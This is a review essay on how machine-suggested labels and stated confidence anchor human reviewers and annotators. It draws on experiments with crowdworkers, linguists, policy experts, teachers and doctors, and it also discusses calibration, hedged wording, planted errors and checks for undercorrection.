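Anchoring may happen partly because adjusting takes effort and people stop early. If so, more time should help even when the label comes first. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) tested this by having 47 online workers predict which students would pass a class. They judged 36 student records with the model's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per record, in blocks of nine, and couldn't move on early.

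The researchers reversed eight of the model's correct predictions. People rejected 48 percent of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. On the other 28 records, they disagreed with the model about 10 percent of the time with either time limit. On these figures, the extra time made people better at telling wrong labels from right ones, which the change of order did not do.

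The estimate is very imprecise, though. The confidence interval covers a rise of 1.5 to 27 percentage points over the extra 15 seconds. Collins adds that the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and he suspects a mistake in the published chart because 10 percent disagreement seems too low to believe.

His main objection is still that it was reasonable to follow a model described as 85 percent accurate, even though it was right on only 66.5 percent of the test cases. Among the cases the workers saw, it was right on 58.3 percent, because some predictions had been reversed. But the objection doesn't explain why workers rejected more of the planted errors when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10, since the stated accuracy was the same for both.

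What a project should conclude depends on how accurate its model is. Collins suspects that if the model had really been 85 percent accurate, the problem would have been that people followed it too little. He cites a 2024 analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and others, which found that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. If reviewers already overrule a good tool too often, a project shouldn't encourage them to do it more.

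In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tried to save time by giving people 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Overall accuracy was about the same as with a fixed 18 seconds. Collins points out that whenever people followed fewer wrong predictions in this experiment, they followed fewer right ones too. This makes the cleaner result of the first experiment harder to trust.

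Judging first also takes longer. An extra 15 seconds per text adds up to about 42 hours over 10,000 texts. In that time, a second person could read about 5,000 of the texts without seeing the labels, at half a minute each.

### Hidden labels and planted errors

Two measures that take less work show how many of the machine's errors go uncorrected, though they don't correct the errors themselves. The first is to hide the label on a random share of the texts. If reviewers call 40 percent of those texts toxic and 60 percent of the rest, the label is probably responsible for the difference. Two hundred hidden labels are enough to detect a gap that size, since chance would rarely move the 40 percent by more than seven points. They are too few for rare categories, because a theme found in four of 200 texts could have a true frequency anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 percent.

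The judges should ideally be new to the task, because lingering influence from labels they saw earlier would make the effect of seeing the label first look smaller than it is.

The second measure is to plant wrong labels on texts whose answers are already known and count how many the reviewers accept. This gives the undercorrection rate directly, but only for the kind of error planted. In the experiment on student records, the labels that the researchers had not reversed included seven genuine errors by the model. People rejected just under three of those 28 labels on average. Even if every rejection fell on a genuine error, they caught only about 40 percent of them, compared with 48 to 67 percent of the planted ones. (This relies on the chart that Collins doubts.)

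This difference makes sense because a reversed prediction contradicts a record that the model had classified correctly, so a careful person can see that something is wrong, while a genuine error tends to occur where the record is misleading. A project that tests reviewers with deliberately absurd labels will therefore overestimate how well they catch the machine's errors. A better test would reuse the machine's real errors, on texts whose correct labels experts have since determined without seeing the machine's.

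Planting too many errors can change the behaviour the check is supposed to measure, because reviewers who notice many absurd labels may start rejecting good ones. Rastogi and colleagues limited theirs to eight because more might make people stop trusting the model, and Agudo and colleagues made sure in their second experiment that the first rating each person saw was correct.

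## Does the label's stated confidence change how far people follow it?

Many programs show more than a label. Next to "hateful", a reviewer may see the tool's overall accuracy, for example that it is right on 87 percent of posts, a figure that is the same for every post. The reviewer may instead see the tool's confidence in this one label or, if a language model produced it, a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but this seems hateful". People can use overall accuracy to decide how much to rely on the tool, but they need information that varies from label to label to decide which labels to doubt.

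### How far should a belief move?

Suppose a reviewer reads a post and thinks it is 40 percent likely to be hateful, and a tool then labels it hateful. If the tool is right on 90 percent of hateful posts and 90 percent of harmless ones, the reviewer's belief should rise to about 86 percent by Bayes' rule (0.40 × 0.9 against 0.60 × 0.1). If the tool is right on only 70 percent of each, belief should rise to about 61 percent. The post is more likely hateful than not in both cases, but with the weaker tool the reviewer should still expect about a 39 percent chance that the label is wrong.

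This assumes the tool's errors are independent of the reviewer's, which often won't be true. If the tool's label depends on the same slur that made the reviewer suspicious, the label mostly repeats evidence the reviewer has already counted, so the reviewer's belief should rise by less.

An accuracy figure can be true and still mislead badly when the category is rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful, a tool that is 90 percent accurate on both hateful and harmless posts will flag 90 of the hateful ones and 990 of the harmless ones, so 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. A reviewer who thought a post had a 1 percent chance of being hateful should raise that to only about 8 percent after the tool flags it.

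Confidence in a single label avoids this problem only if it is calibrated for that category, meaning that about 70 percent of the labels shown with 70 percent confidence are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) use a standard measure of calibration, expected calibration error. It groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a tool gets 40 of 50 labels right at 90 percent confidence and 30 of 50 right at 60 percent confidence, the gaps are ten points and zero, so the calibration error is five points.

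A tool can have a calibration error of zero and still be misleading. If the tool in the rare-category example showed "90 percent" beside every label, its confidence would match its accuracy, because it is right on 9,000 of the 10,000 posts. But only one in 12 of its "hateful" labels is right. A project team therefore has to check calibration separately for each label it cares about.

Readers also can't use the repeated "90 percent" to tell which labels are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, called discrimination, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

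A reviewer should give a confidence figure more weight when it is calibrated for the category than when it measures overall accuracy, because the calibrated figure already accounts for how rare hateful posts are. If one post in ten is hateful, the odds that a post is hateful are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at it. A calibrated confidence of 90 percent raises those odds to 9 to 1, multiplying them by 81. The reviewer who thought the post was 40 percent likely to be hateful had odds of 2 to 3, which now become 54 to 1, or about 98 percent (again assuming independent errors). Few reviewers will do this arithmetic, and none can if the interface doesn't show which kind of figure "90 percent" is.

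### Telling people how accurate the tool is

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid crowdworkers had written the fakes for an earlier study. The labels came from a simple classifier (a linear support vector machine) that was right on 87 percent of the reviews. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

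Unaided people were right 51.1 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy was 61.9 percent among people who saw the label and 74.6 percent among those who also read that the machine was about 87 percent accurate. The sentence about accuracy added almost 13 points, slightly more than the label added alone.

However, following the machine more was very likely to improve people's scores in this task, since anyone who accepted every label would have scored about 87%. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, point out that the kinds of help given in the hotel experiment made people more willing to accept the label whether it was right or wrong. People who saw the accuracy figure did follow right labels significantly more often than wrong ones, but the figure was the same for every label, so they must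 have used the reviews to tell them apart.

Lai and Tan also told some groups, falsely, that the machine was 70, 60 or 50 percent accurate. The labels stayed the same. People followed them a little less as the claimed accuracy fell, but even those who read "50 percent" followed them more than people who read nothing about accuracy. Half of the reviews were fake, so a tool that is right half the time does no better than chance, and its label shouldn't change anyone's mind. Collins's defence, that it is reasonable to act on a credible claim about accuracy, therefore doesn't work here.

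Perhaps people took the presence of an accuracy figure as a sign that someone had tested the tool and found it good enough to use. When the message added that the machine was correct "5 out of 10 times", people followed it about ten points less often, a rate not significantly different from the rate with no accuracy statement. A project that reports accuracy should probably use counts like this.

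### Confidence in each label

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy provide the clearest test of whether confidence makes people more selective, though their study did not use texts. They had 72 online workers read short profiles from the 1994 US census and predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers gave their own answer first and then chose between it and a statistical model's. Half saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated, and they chose equal numbers of profiles from each confidence level.

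Workers who didn't see the model's confidence chose its answer about equally often regardless of how confident it was. Those who did see it chose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60. The pattern was the same for workers who had to decide, without seeing the model's answer, whether to hand it the case. Seeing the confidence therefore helped workers be more selective about when to rely on the model.

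Final accuracy didn't improve, however. The workers alone were right on 65 percent of profiles and the model on 75 percent, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Its low-confidence predictions were weak, but people's own judgments on those profiles were slightly weaker, so falling back on them didn't help. People seldom disagreed with the high-confidence predictions, so there was little to gain from trusting those more.

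Relying on the model only when it is confident improves accuracy only if people do better than the model on the cases where it is unsure. They did in the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, but raters who saw the model's verdict with its confidence caught fewer of its mistakes than unaided raters did. In that setting, using the confidence to decide which sentences people should judge was safer than showing it to them beside a verdict.

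*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a better result with texts. Crowdworkers either judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test. The labels came from versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The researchers chose items on which the model was about as accurate as people and adjusted the confidence scores for the reviews because the originals were poorly calibrated.

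On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent, while people who saw the label with its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. They also beat both unaided people and the model on the other two tasks. Their relative gain over unaided people was about 20 percent on the reasoning questions but only about 2 percent on the book reviews, where the model was right on few of the items that people found hard.

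The confidence scores for the reviews did contain useful information. For both kinds of review, the model was right on 24 of the 25 labels it was more confident about and on 18 of the other 25. Suppose someone accepted the 25 confident labels on the beer reviews, judged the rest alone, and was right on 82 percent of those. They would score 89 percent overall, which is what the people in the experiment scored. (The less confident half may have been harder for people too, in which case the score would be lower.)

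This doesn't show that people used the scores in this way, or even that the scores helped. Everyone who saw a label also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Bansal and colleagues left out a label-only group because they wanted to test whether explanations help beyond showing confidence, and they don't seem to. The explanations were highlighted words in the reviews and short written arguments for the reasoning questions. Explaining only the model's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and, on the beer reviews and reasoning questions, less accurate when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall.

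Another interface showed the case for both answers, but only when the machine's confidence was low. As intended, people agreed less with those labels. They still weren't significantly more accurate, even though workers in all these groups learned after every item whether they had been right, which few annotators do.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Language models usually express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2023 experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing that July, and four were right and four were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, one group in the first person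 ("I'm not sure, but") and the other in general terms ("It's not clear, but"). Everyone could also search the web.

The table gives people's estimated accuracy in percent. (Each column comes from a separate regression, so the last isn't the average of the other two.)

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9 | 64.7 | 74.2 |
| Plain answers | 88.5 | 33.0 | 63.9 |
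| General hedges on half | 88.7 | 40.1 | 67.9 |
| First-person hedges on half | 90.2 | 47.8 | 72.8 |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 percent and significantly raised their overall accuracy. People who never saw the AI's answers matched them 58.4 percent of the time, so the hedges removed only about a quarter of the agreement that seeing the answers had added.

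General hedges had smaller, non-significant effects than first-person hedges, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters. The comparison within each group makes this less certain, because a general hedge lowered agreement with an answer from 84.7 to 70.9 percent, while a first-person hedge lowered it only from 79.5 to 73.4 percent.

Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have made people check. In the first-person group, the share who said they had based their answer on their own web search rose from 23 percent for plain answers to 34 percent for hedged ones. The habit may have carried over to plain answers, because when a plain answer was wrong, this group was still right more often than people who never saw any hedges (43.6 against 33.0 percent). A reviewer who has to decide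 whether a remark counts as "basing decisions on data" can't look up the answer, so a hedge might change the reviewer's label without improving it.

In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by 3.7 points when the AI was right. At those rates, a hedge helps on balance only if the answer has less than about a 69 percent chance of being right. For general hedges, the threshold is about 57 percent. These estimates are rough, but they imply that a model that is usually right would eventually do harm by hedging everything. The first-person group was already less willing than the other two groups to use the system again.

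Hedges had a far stronger effect in a simulated trivia task. The 2024 study *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96 percent of the time when it began with "I am certain it's". The rate was 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure" and only 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure", though few writers would intend a difference between them. Steyvers and colleagues note that the task didn't use real model outputs. In the medical experiment, a full paragraph with linked sources followed each hedge, and people still agreed with most hedged answers. A bare label such as "hateful" gives people less information than a paragraph, so a hedge on it may have more influence than the medical results suggest.

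### What people infer when the model states no confidence

Language models often produce a usable estimate of their own accuracy that readers never see. Steyvers and colleagues took this estimate from the probabilities that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o assigned to possible answers. Participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

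The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answer without helping them tell whether it was right. This may partly explain why wrong explanations mislead people in fact-checking.

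In a second experiment, the explanations stated that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of its actual confidence. When the researchers looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's probabilities, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most had no specialist knowledge of subjects such as physics, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39 percent of the time. As with the census profiles, knowing when to doubt the model did little to help people who couldn't supply a better answer.

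### Overconfident and underconfident labels

All of this gets worse if the stated confidence is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this with photographs of cities in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. People guessed where each photo came from, saw an AI's suggestion and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70 percent of photos in all three groups of 42 people, but its stated confidence averaged 60 percent in one group, 70 in another and 80 in the third.

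| Average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted (percent) | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent (too low) | 40 | 6.5 |
| 70 percent (calibrated) | 57 | 11.9 |
| 80 percent (too high) | 70 | 7.2 |

Shifting the AI's stated confidence by ten points in either direction removed about two-fifths of the benefit people got from having the AI. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the stated confidence was too high and rejected more correct ones when it was too low. Fewer than three in ten people in either group recognised the miscalibration. This fits with the greenhouse-gas experiment, where Beck and colleagues concluded that annotators don't form a strong and lasting impression of a tool's accuracy from its first few suggestions.

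In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but they also trusted the AI's suggestions less and rejected more of the correct ones. Their final results didn't significantly improve. Correcting the AI's stated confidence is probably better than warning people about it.

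Projects can calibrate a tool's confidence by comparing it with the tool's accuracy on a sample of texts and adjusting the scores, as Bansal and colleagues did. The sample needs labels from people who haven't seen the tool's. The invented tool from the beginning is right on 80 texts out of 100, but it appeared to be right on 88 when it was scored against labels from reviewers who had seen its answers first. Anyone who calibrated it on those reviewers' labels would set its average confidence eight percentage points too high, and the next reviewers would accept more of its errors because of that inflated confidence.

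### The reviewer's own confidence

By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who is already sure should shift less toward the label than one who is guessing, and people seem to do this. In an experiment with puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which one of 27 participants had first given a different answer from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36 percent when it was highest. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group. Being sure is also a good reason to resist the AI's answer only for people who tend to be right when they are sure.

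Seeing a label can also make people surer than they should be. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants classified news articles, then saw an AI's label and could revise their answer. Their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the AI's label matched the reference label. It rose even when the AI's label was completely different from the reference, although participants' agreement with the reference fell from 26 to 18 percent on those articles. Projects that send uncertain cases to a second person should therefore ask reviewers how sure they are before showing them the machine's label.

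## Are experts less affected?

Expertise can mean at least four things when a project hires experts to check for wrong machine labels. Suppose a program labels the post "You people never learn" toxic. Someone with subject knowledge, such as a resident who knows about the town's constant roadworks, may realise that the writer means the council. An annotator trained in the labeling task knows whether insults to officials count as toxic under the guidelines. Someone with long experience of the tool may have noticed that it flags almost any post containing "you people". A moderator with professional responsibility is accountable for wrongly deleted posts. The same person may have all four kinds of expertise or only one.

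Experts can also look more resistant to machine labels than they are. Suppose a tool mislabels 20 texts. Novices would make the same mistake on eight of them without seeing the labels and on 12 after seeing them. Experts would make the same mistake on two without the labels and on six with them. The undercorrection rate is 60 percent for novices and 30 percent for experts, but the labels added four errors in each group. The experts' lower rate is due entirely to their better unaided judgment. A study needs an unaided control for both groups to test whether expertise reduces the label's influence.

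### Linguists with and without training

Dandapat, Biswas and colleagues (2009), in *Complex Linguistic Annotation*, came close to isolating the effect of task training. Four people with at least a postgraduate degree in linguistics tagged words in Bangla. Two trained in person, practised on three or four small sets of sentences with feedback, and worked under close supervision. The other two taught themselves from written guidelines and worked alone.

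Each annotator tagged some text from scratch and also corrected a program's tags on the same text. The researchers used two versions of the program, one 67 percent accurate and the other 81 percent accurate. The table shows what percentage of the annotators' corrected tags matched the tags they had chosen from scratch.

| | Correcting the weaker program | Correcting the better program |
|---|---|---|
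| Trained annotator 1 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| Trained annotator 2 | 89.8 | 90.1 |
| Self-trained annotator 1 | 74.2 | 64.8 |
| Self-trained annotator 2 | 81.8 | 77.8 |

Dandapat and colleagues conclude that the program strongly influenced the self-trained annotators and slightly influenced the trained ones. A more detailed set of tags gave the same pattern.

But people who don't know the rules well may tag the same word differently on two occasions, even without seeing a program's tags. This is a serious possibility here because the self-trained annotators' errors followed no consistent pattern. Having them tag some text from scratch twice would have shown how much of the mismatch was ordinary inconsistency. There was also no gold standard, so some of the changes may have been improvements.

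The self-trained annotators matched their own earlier tags less often when they corrected the better program's tags. Dandapat and colleagues suggest that this program's mistakes were mostly on ambiguous words, where an untrained person would miss them. That explains why the mistakes were harder to spot, but not why fewer of them would produce more mismatches. Perhaps the annotators checked less carefully because most of the tags looked right. With two people and at most about 1,000 words for each version of the program, the difference could also come from the particular texts.

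The self-trained annotators' mistakes do show what training can add. Under the guidelines, annotators were to tag a foreign word by its grammatical role if it was written in Bangla script, and as a foreign word if it was in a foreign script. Neither self-trained annotator applied this rule consistently, despite having a degree in linguistics. An annotator who has forgotten the rule can't tell when the program's tag is wrong under it. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, too, people most often missed errors that broke the written definitions.

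### Doctors and teachers labelling students' reasoning

In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) studied people who knew both the subject and the task. University students had written short German texts explaining how they diagnosed a fictional patient's illness or a fictional pupil's behavioural problems. Five medical experts and four teaching experts marked the reasoning steps in these texts, such as proposing a hypothesis or evaluating evidence. Each expert had already labelled 250 texts without help.

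Three of the medical experts and two of the teaching experts then received suggestions from a small neural network, while two people in each field continued without them. The network was mediocre, with an F1 of 0.63 on the medical texts and 0.55 on the teaching texts. The researchers told the experts to accept a suggestion only if they would have chosen the same label themselves.

The experts who saw suggestions accepted a little over half of them. In both fields, their chance-corrected agreement with the network was about 0.1 higher than that of the unaided experts. Before anyone saw suggestions, the two groups had differed by no more than 0.03, so the suggestions probably had some influence even on experts.

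Schulz and colleagues call the bias negligible, mainly because an expert with suggestions agreed with an unaided expert about as well as two unaided experts agreed with each other. They also slipped 50 old texts in among new ones without telling anyone. The experts with suggestions matched their own earlier labels about as well as the unaided experts did, which is the comparison missing from the Bangla study. (Some of the old texts came from a phase in which they had already had suggestions.)

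These checks make a large effect unlikely. But experts often disagree on this task, so a suggestion can change an expert's choice in a close case without making the result look unusual. Small shifts in the same direction can still matter in the finished dataset. Schulz and colleagues used majority votes and meetings to decide the final labels, and three of the five medical experts had seen the same suggestions. If all three accepted a wrong one, they had a majority regardless of how the two unaided experts voted.

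### Policy experts and their own list of topics

The effect was much larger when experts assigned topics to interviews. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) worked with four international policy experts, one of whom specialised in India. The texts were transcripts of hour-long interviews about India's AI policy, and the suggestions came from a preview version of GPT-4.

The experts first drew up lists of topics. Two of them saw 22 topics from the model, and two worked without them. The pair who saw the model's topics mostly merged or removed them instead of adding their own, and agreed on 12. The unaided pair agreed on 27, many of them closely tailored to the interviews. All four then discussed both lists and settled on 20 topics. The model's list had nothing on five of these, including policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping.

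The difference in length could reflect personal style, since each group had only two people and the two unaided experts had listed 21 and 14 topics. The five missing topics are more informative. They were fairly rare in the interviews, and nothing reminds a reviewer who starts from the model's list to look for them. The experts who had worked without the list could raise them in the discussion.

In the second part, each expert assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one unaided and one with GPT-4's labels already in place. The experts' chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4 averaged 0.44 without its labels and 0.72 with them. The increase ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 across interviews. The experts also worked faster with the labels, at 225 words per minute instead of 96, excluding one person whose work was interrupted.

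Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, calculated from 176 paragraphs in each condition. Chance differences between paragraphs therefore can't easily explain the result for these four experts, but the p-value doesn't show that other experts would behave the same way. All four agreed with the model more when they saw its labels. If the labels had no effect and each expert was equally likely to agree more in either condition, this would still happen one time in 16.

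These experts had studied policy for years and had helped write the topics and definitions they were applying, so ignorance of the subject or the codebook is unlikely to explain their large shift towards the model's labels. We can't tell from the study whether people without that knowledge would have shifted further.

### Does a warning help?

Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, adapted this design to test a warning. Six analysts read 23 improvement plans written by school principals in Missouri. They drew up a list of topics from 11 of the plans, then assigned those topics to the other 12. Each analyst assigned topics under three conditions: without suggestions, with a language model's suggestions, and with those suggestions and an instruction to be sceptical because of anchoring.

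Agreement with the model averaged 54.6 percent without suggestions, 73.4 percent with them, and 71.4 percent with both suggestions and the warning. If the whole increase came from anchoring, the warning removed about a tenth of it. The warning didn't seem to help with drawing up topics either. The two analysts who received it listed 11 topics, seven of which matched the model's. The two who saw suggestions without it listed eight, three of which matched.

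The analysts assigned topics in a fixed order, starting without suggestions and ending with the warning. Practice may therefore explain why they worked fastest in the last condition. The warning may also have had less effect because they had just worked with suggestions that carried no warning. A warning given at the start might work better. In a follow-up to the experiment on imaginary tissue samples, for example, warning people about AI errors reduced their tendency to repeat the machine's mistakes later.

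Akter and colleagues also tested each of the 13 topics separately and found no significant difference between conditions in how often the analysts identified it. This is compatible with the rise in agreement, because if the model's labels lead an analyst to assign "attendance" to one paragraph instead of another, agreement with the model changes but the topic's frequency doesn't.

The analysis was also too imprecise to rule out important changes in frequency. Unaided analysts found "academic assessments" in about 20 percent of the passages. With suggestions and the warning, the estimate was six points higher, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from a seven-point fall to a 19-point rise. In the New York interviews, the share of excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" rose by 7.5 points. A change of that size could have gone undetected for most of the topics in the school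 plans.

### Teachers correcting grades

A much larger experiment tested professionals on a task with a clearer answer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had 1,339 Greek teachers review a student's exercise in their own subject. A list beside the exercise marked each of its five parts as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade. Every teacher also saw a grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI system. This grade was too harsh for some exercises, which had four parts right and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one part right and deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

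The table shows how many points, on average, the teachers' grades were from the fair grade. Anyone who left the grade at 5 was three points off.

| Who supposedly gave the 5 | Too harsh | Too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| An AI system | 1.58 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points when the grade was too harsh. They report this as a 22 percent increase, though the simple averages differ by only 14 percent. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

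The averages don't show how often teachers missed errors. A gap of 1.5 points could mean that half of the teachers left the 5 unchanged and half gave the fair grade, or that everyone moved halfway. But the averages do show that many teachers didn't fully correct the grade, even with the list in front of them.

The teachers corrected the lenient grade less fully than the harsh one, whoever had supposedly given it. They may have been reluctant to give any student a 2. In comments after the experiment, some mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances as reasons to adjust a grade, so part of the "error" may reflect a different idea of fairness.

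All the teachers saw the 5, so the experiment can compare deference to an AI with deference to a colleague, but it can't measure how much the 5 itself influenced them. A group that graded without seeing a suggested grade would be especially useful for the lenient grade, because some teachers might have given that student more than a 2 anyway.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh AI grade because they thought the AI was more competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both situations. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit their choice.

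The effect of the AI label on harsh grades did not vary significantly with teaching experience. It was statistically significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. This doesn't establish that the groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some confidence intervals overlap. The result for teachers confident with technology resembles the finding in the greenhouse-gas experiment that people with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. Neither study supports the idea that enthusiasm for technology makes someone a better checker.

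Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered another trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, which will compare how teachers use good and bad AI advice and test whether this varies with their experience and previous use of AI.

### Soldiers, police and doctors

One might expect security staff to resist bad advice because their mistakes can cost lives. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

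The West Point cadets were less prone than the public to misplaced trust or distrust in the algorithm. They had received military training and lessons about AI, and they expected to use such systems in their careers. The result is encouraging for teaching staff about AI, but West Point also selects its students, and the public sample included people from several countries, so the effect of the lessons can't be separated from these other differences. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training was responsible.

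Police officers were less flexible in a 2024 study by Haque and others, which Choi and colleagues summarise. The officers stuck with the first map an algorithm produced, even after the researchers repeatedly suggested considering alternatives. But judging a flagged message differs from working with maps or military targets, because the officer has to interpret slang, jokes and threats. Neither study therefore shows how often police, border or intelligence staff would accept a wrong "dangerous" label on a text.

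Medicine provides a more direct comparison between experts and laypeople. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong among physicians when a language model's explanation came first. The researchers had not expected to see it so clearly in experienced clinicians.

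But experts can also trust a machine too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The veterinary radiologists who kept almost all of their first answers made a similar mistake.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information, even though both may be based on the same shadow in the image. Medical knowledge helps a radiologist interpret the shadow, but a radiologist can't use it to tell whether the AI relied on that shadow.

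### Which kind of expertise protects?

The best evidence of protection is for task training, at least where written rules settle the answer, but even there the evidence is thin and the protection is incomplete. The parsers still influenced the MIT students after months of training, and in Fort and Sagot's experiment the more experienced annotator was the one who did worse with the poor tagger.

Knowing the subject should help a reviewer notice a factual mistake, such as a symptom that doesn't fit a diagnosis. It seems to help less when several labels are defensible, because an expert can usually find a reason to accept the machine's label. This may be why the policy experts moved so far towards GPT-4's topics.

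Experience with the tool may not help unless reviewers find out when it was wrong. In the study of diagnostic reasoning, the gap between aided and unaided experts' agreement with the network did not shrink over the first three phases with suggestions. It was 0.08, 0.07 and 0.14 for the medical texts, and 0.10, 0.08 and 0.14 for the teaching texts. The texts differed between phases, so the last increase may not mean much. The policy experts who drew up topics with GPT-4's help said they doubted its broad labels at first but grew more comfortable with them.

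None of these experiments held people responsible for real mistakes. The Greek teachers graded an invented case, and their only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey. The Snapchat moderators judged posts from a public dataset, so their resistance to wrong explanations isn't evidence that responsibility protects people. Comparing them with the crowdworkers in other hate-speech experiments doesn't show this either, because the posts, explanations and instructions were different.

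Of the text experiments described here, the Bangla study comes closest to comparing experts and novices on the same texts and labels. But all four of its annotators were linguists, and their sets of texts only partly overlapped.

Diagnostic reasoning would be a good task for a proper comparison. According to *Challenges in the Automatic Analysis of Students' Diagnostic Reasoning* (2018), which describes how the labels were developed, annotators can understand the guidelines without knowing the scheme beforehand. Researchers could recruit doctors and people without medical knowledge, train a random half of each group in the labels, and then show the machine's suggestions to a random half of each of the four groups. Everyone would label the same texts, including some that the machine had actually mislabeled. If training protects people, the suggestions should add fewer errors among trained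 annotators than among untrained ones, whether or not they are doctors.
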